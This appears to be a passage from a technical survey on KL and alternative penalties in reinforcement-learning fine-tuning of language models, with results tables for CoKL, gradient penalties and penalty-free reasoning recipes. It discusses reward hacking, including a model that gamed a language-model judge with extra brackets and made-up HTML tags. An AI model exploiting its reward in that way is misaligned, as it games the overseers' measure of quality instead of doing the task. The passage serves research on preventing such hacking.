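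| Exponent m | Weight on ordinary token | Weight on critical token |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| 150 | 0.86 | 10⁻⁹ |
| 500 | 0.61 | 10⁻³⁰ |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0 |

The main experiment used an exponent of 150. The model's chance of getting critical tokens right rose and stayed high with the weighted penalty, but kept falling back towards its starting level with the ordinary one. Exponents from 10 to 500 all did slightly better than the ordinary penalty, though the error margins were large. At 10,000, performance dropped sharply, presumably because almost no penalty remained on any token.

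The weight depends only on uncertainty, not on whether a token matters. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, an even choice between two synonyms has a J of 0.94, so an exponent of 150 removes nearly all the penalty there too. When the model is writing ordinary prose, the method might act much like a lower β.

It also doesn't help where the reference gives a wrong token a very high probability, as Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge. If the reference gives the right token a one-in-a-million chance and another token a probability near 1, J is close to 1 and the penalty applies in full.

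### Constraining only the mix of correct answers

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the penalty to some responses and not to others. It starts from forward KL, the order with the reference first. Let Z be a policy's total probability of a correct response, π⁺ its distribution among correct responses and π⁻ its distribution among incorrect ones. Forward KL then splits into three parts:

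$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi) = \mathrm{KL}(Z_{\text{ref}}\|Z) + Z_{\text{ref}}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^+_{\text{ref}}\|\pi^+) + (1-Z_{\text{ref}})\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^-_{\text{ref}}\|\pi^-)$$

The first part holds accuracy near the reference's level, and the third preserves the reference's distribution over incorrect responses. The paper's method, correctness-conditioned KL regularization (CoKL), penalises only KL(π⁺_ref‖π⁺). The policy can then move all its probability to correct responses without penalty, as long as it keeps their relative frequencies the same as in the reference.

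The table gives the probability of a correct response from the optimal policy under each penalty, with a reward of 1 for correct responses and 0 for others.

| Correct under the reference | β | Usual KL | Forward KL | CoKL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 23% | 32% | 100% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 99.96% | 91% | 100% |
| One in a million | 1 | 0.0003% | 0.1% | 100% |
| One in a million | 0.1 | 2.2% | 90% | 100% |

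The optimal policy under the usual penalty loses almost no accuracy unless β is large or correct responses are very rare, so CoKL's theoretical advantage is small at common settings. Correct solutions that are rare under the reference policy also stay rare under CoKL. If the reference policy is right 10% of the time and produces one particular correct solution with probability one in a million, CoKL's optimum raises that probability only to one in 100,000.

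The experiments tested whether models forget one skill while learning another. The researchers trained Qwen3 models on mathematics, then on chat with a learned reward model. Each cell below gives the mathematics score followed by the chat score. A mathematics score of 100 is the level before chat training, and 0 is the level after chat training without a penalty. A chat score of 0 is the level before chat training, and 100 is the level after chat training without a penalty.

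| Penalty during chat training | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| Usual KL | 68 / 85 | 26 / 102 | −340 / 78 |
| Usual KL, correct responses only | 48 / 87 | 5 / 102 | 4 / 89 |
| Forward KL | 71 / 93 | 73 / 98 | 45 / 102 |
| Forward KL, correct responses only | 74 / 95 | 73 / 98 | 43 / 104 |
| CoKL | 72 / 101 | 75 / 101 | 46 / 104 |

Most of the benefit seems to come from using forward KL, which was much better at preserving mathematical ability in the two larger models. CoKL adds at most about two points in mathematics over ordinary forward KL. (The −340 means the 4B model lost more mathematical ability with the usual penalty than with none. The scale exaggerates this difference if the unpenalised model lost little.) The chat scores came from the same reward model that supplied the chat rewards, so we can't use those scores to detect over-optimisation.

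CoKL needs a way to tell which responses are correct. For graded rewards, the paper suggests counting every response that scores above a threshold as correct. With a learned reward model, this would let the policy move freely towards responses that the reward model overrates. However, an overrated response that the reference policy rarely gives would stay rare relative to the other accepted responses.

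### Other divergences

Other divergences penalize rare responses very differently. The table compares the penalties for raising a response's probability from one in a million to 50% and for cutting it from 50% to one in a million.

| Divergence | Takes up the rare response | Drops the common response |
|---|---|---|
| Usual KL | 6.2 | 0.69 |
| Forward KL | 0.69 | 6.2 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.22 | 0.22 |
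| Chi-squared | 250,000 | 1.0 |

Jensen–Shannon divergence averages the KL divergences of the two policies from their midpoint. It never exceeds 0.69, so a moderate reward can outweigh it no matter how rare the response was under the reference policy. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) proposes forward KL or Jensen–Shannon penalties to stop reasoning models from losing variety.

Chi-squared divergence is the sum of π²/π_ref over all responses, minus one. Under this penalty, the one-in-a-million response needs a reward advantage of about a million times β to reach 50% probability, compared with 13.8β under the usual KL penalty and 2β under forward KL. But chi-squared also limits the damage from reward errors. If the comparisons come from the reference, the divergence equals C² − 1, where C is the factor by which a reward model's error can grow as the policy moves away from the reference. Chi-squared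 is therefore a reasonable choice for a fixed dataset, where nobody can check whether a rare response is good, but a poor one for exploration.

Some training runs use forward KL without intending to. For each sampled token, a common estimator called K3 computes

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi} - 1 - \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi}$$

The average of the K3 estimator is the usual KL divergence. But *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) points out that if the trainer puts K3 directly into the loss, its gradient is that of forward KL for each token. In that paper's tests on mathematics problems, putting K3 in the loss gave stable training, but subtracting the plain log-ratio from the reward, which gives the correct gradient for the usual KL, did better. Subtracting K3 from the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β. A poor result with a KL penalty may therefore be due to the estimator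 rather than the penalty itself.

### Penalising the gradient

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the source of the reset results on Reddit summaries, also tests a penalty that involves no reference model:

$$\text{maximise } J(\pi) - \gamma\,\|\nabla J(\pi)\|^2$$

Here J is the average score from the reward model, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, and γ sets the strength of the penalty.

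The argument is that exploitable errors tend to be sharp peaks in the learned reward. Two nearly identical responses should have nearly the same true quality, so a reward model that scores them very differently must be wrong about at least one. When a policy is on such a peak, a small change in its parameters lowers the score a lot. Penalising the gradient directly steers training towards flatter regions, while resets seem to do so as a side effect.

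The paper proves part of this. Let P be the probability that two sampled responses lie within a distance δ of each other but receive scores more than K apart, and let the true reward change by at most L per unit of distance. The reward model's loss on comparisons between the policy's responses then exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

$$2\,\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(L\delta)\big)^2\,P$$

With K = 2 and Lδ = 0.1, this is about 0.25P, so if a tenth of pairs are this sharp, the excess loss is at least 0.025.

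The proof assumes continuous actions and a smooth true reward, and it also requires a measure of distance between responses. The researchers suggest measuring similarity in meaning, perhaps through the model's internal representations. They concede that correctness in mathematics may not vary smoothly under any such measure, since changing one digit can make a right answer wrong.

The argument also covers only sharp errors. If a reward model overvalues length by a steady amount per word, the reward rises along a broad slope, and this penalty may not stop a policy from climbing it. The researchers warn that their method could even favour a flat region where the reward model is wrong, though they saw no case of this.

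In practice, the trainer computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, computes the gradient again on the same responses and uses the difference. In one set-up this raised the update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds. Generating the responses took 7.4 seconds, so the total time rose by about 1%.

The main test with learned preferences used the AlpacaFarm instructions. The researchers tuned the strength of each penalty separately and stopped each run early based on its win rate. The table gives win rates against the dataset's reference responses.

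| Method | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The gradient penalty did best at every size. In repeats with new starting policies and reward models, its lead over the KL penalty and resets was largest when the reward model was weak, and resets did slightly better than the gradient penalty with the most accurate reward model.

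Ono and colleagues propose a different replacement for a similar reason. They argue that a KL penalty controls how far the policy moves but not in which direction. In their sweep on Reddit summaries, raising β kept the policy close to the reference but also reduced exploration. Their method, which weakens updates where the reward model is unreliable, reached a higher peak in true quality than the KL penalty did at any β they tried.

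### Training without a reference penalty

Many recipes for reasoning models now set β to zero. The Allen Institute for AI used β = 0.1 in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) but dropped the penalty later that year in *Olmo 3* (2025), which explains that this allows less restricted updates and caused neither over-optimisation nor instability. *GLM-4.5* (2025) also leaves the KL term out of its reasoning stage.

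*DAPO* (2025), one of the recipes that *Olmo 3* follows, drops the penalty for a different reason. A model that learns to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway, so restricting that movement makes little sense. DAPO also replaces the reward model with a rule that checks the final answer. Training with DAPO raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on the 2024 AIME from near zero to 50%, compared with 30% for basic GRPO. However, the paper attributes the gain to other changes in its breakdown and doesn't test the effect of removing the KL penalty separately.

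These recipes still limit individual updates by clipping. DAPO loosens the upper limit, so a token's probability can rise by 28% per batch instead of 20%. A token at 1% would need 16 batches to reach 50%, down from 22.

The practice is not universal. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that reasoning model, lists five projects that dropped the penalty and two that kept it and also reported large improvements. Several tests suggest why developers drop it:

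- In the second stage of training described in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), a penalty of β = 0.001 pulled the policy almost all the way back to the original model. According to the survey, accuracy on AIME then stalled. Resetting the reference between the stages might have avoided this.
- In *PrAg-PO* (2026), β = 0.04 delayed a collapse in training but gave much lower accuracy than the paper's own method.
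- *ARMOR* (2026) restarted training from the best checkpoint, used that checkpoint as the reference and tried several values of β. None of them made training both stable and able to keep improving.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) provide a more controlled comparison in *AGPO*. Their method learns mainly by making wrong answers less likely, and it rewards correct answers more when they are rare. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B at three values of β, keeping all other settings the same. Each cell gives pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct, followed by pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts is correct.

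| Benchmark | β = 0 | β = 0.0005 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 77.2% / 96.6% | 76.8% / 96.0% | 76.3% / 96.3% |
| Olympiad | 38.6% / 75.3% | 38.0% / 74.5% | 37.4% / 74.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 30.1% / 76.8% | 29.2% / 76.4% | 28.5% / 76.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 11.2% / 57.1% | 10.3% / 57.1% | 10.0% / 56.6% |
| GaoKao 2024 | 61.5% / 81.3% | 60.8% / 81.3% | 60.1% / 81.3% |

Dropping the penalty raised pass@1 by 0.9 to 1.6 points on every benchmark, and pass@256 by less than one point. At this strength, the penalty neither preserved variety nor stopped the policy from reaching many solutions. The result may not hold for other algorithms, because Xu and colleagues say PPO and GRPO depend more on the penalty. They also saw performance decline at β = 0 when training continued for hundreds of steps.

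A penalty may matter more when the data are out of date. *A Comedy of Estimators* found that, in asynchronous training on an arithmetic game, runs without a KL penalty were less stable than runs with either of the two better-behaved versions of the penalty.

### Why the results may not carry over to preferences

The gradient-penalty researchers also trained models on the same school mathematics problems with two kinds of reward. One came from a program that checked the answer and its format. The other came from a small language model that was given the correct answer and graded each response from 1 to 5. The table gives true accuracy on new problems.

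| Reward | Model | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Program | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language-model judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language-model judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

When the program supplied the reward, the KL penalty did not help and held back the smaller model. When the judge supplied the reward, the larger model's accuracy fell to 1.9% without a penalty, because the policy learned to exploit the judge with extra brackets and made-up HTML tags.

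A program that checks final answers makes few mistakes, even when the reasoning is in an unfamiliar style. A learned reward model, however, becomes less reliable on responses unlike those in its training comparisons. Without the KL penalty (β = 0), only the update limit and the length of training keep the policy's responses close to the ones in those comparisons.

A program can also check only part of what matters, such as whether a response follows a formatting instruction but not whether the response is good. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) addresses this by using the reference model's probabilities to calibrate the reward, so the reference model still restrains the policy through the reward. Even without a KL penalty (β = 0), the method improved compliance with the instructions and largely preserved the quality of the responses.

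Direct tests of β = 0 with learned rewards have given conflicting results. On AlpacaFarm, the KL penalty raised win rates by 4 to 9 percentage points over no penalty. Early stopping alone can't explain the gain, since the runs without a penalty also stopped early, though the KL runs had the advantage of a tuned coefficient. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found no such benefit when training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a learned judge. Reward hacking, as measured by a stronger judge, was similar at β = 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. This matches what Gao and colleagues found with their gold model. A KL penalty may therefore help with some reward models and fail with others, and setting β to zero is risky without an independent check on quality.

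Large training recipes increasingly mix both kinds of reward. *Olmo 3* trained without a KL penalty and reported no over-optimisation, even though about a fifth of the prompts in its reinforcement learning data were general chat, for which a language model scored responses between 0 and 1. The bounded scores and the large share of checkable tasks may both have helped. *GLM-4.5* used a reward model trained on human preferences in a separate general stage, but gives no KL setting for that stage. For the instruction-following part of the stage, it combined the reward model with fixed rules and a model that writes critiques, and reported no clear reward hacking in about 1,000 steps.
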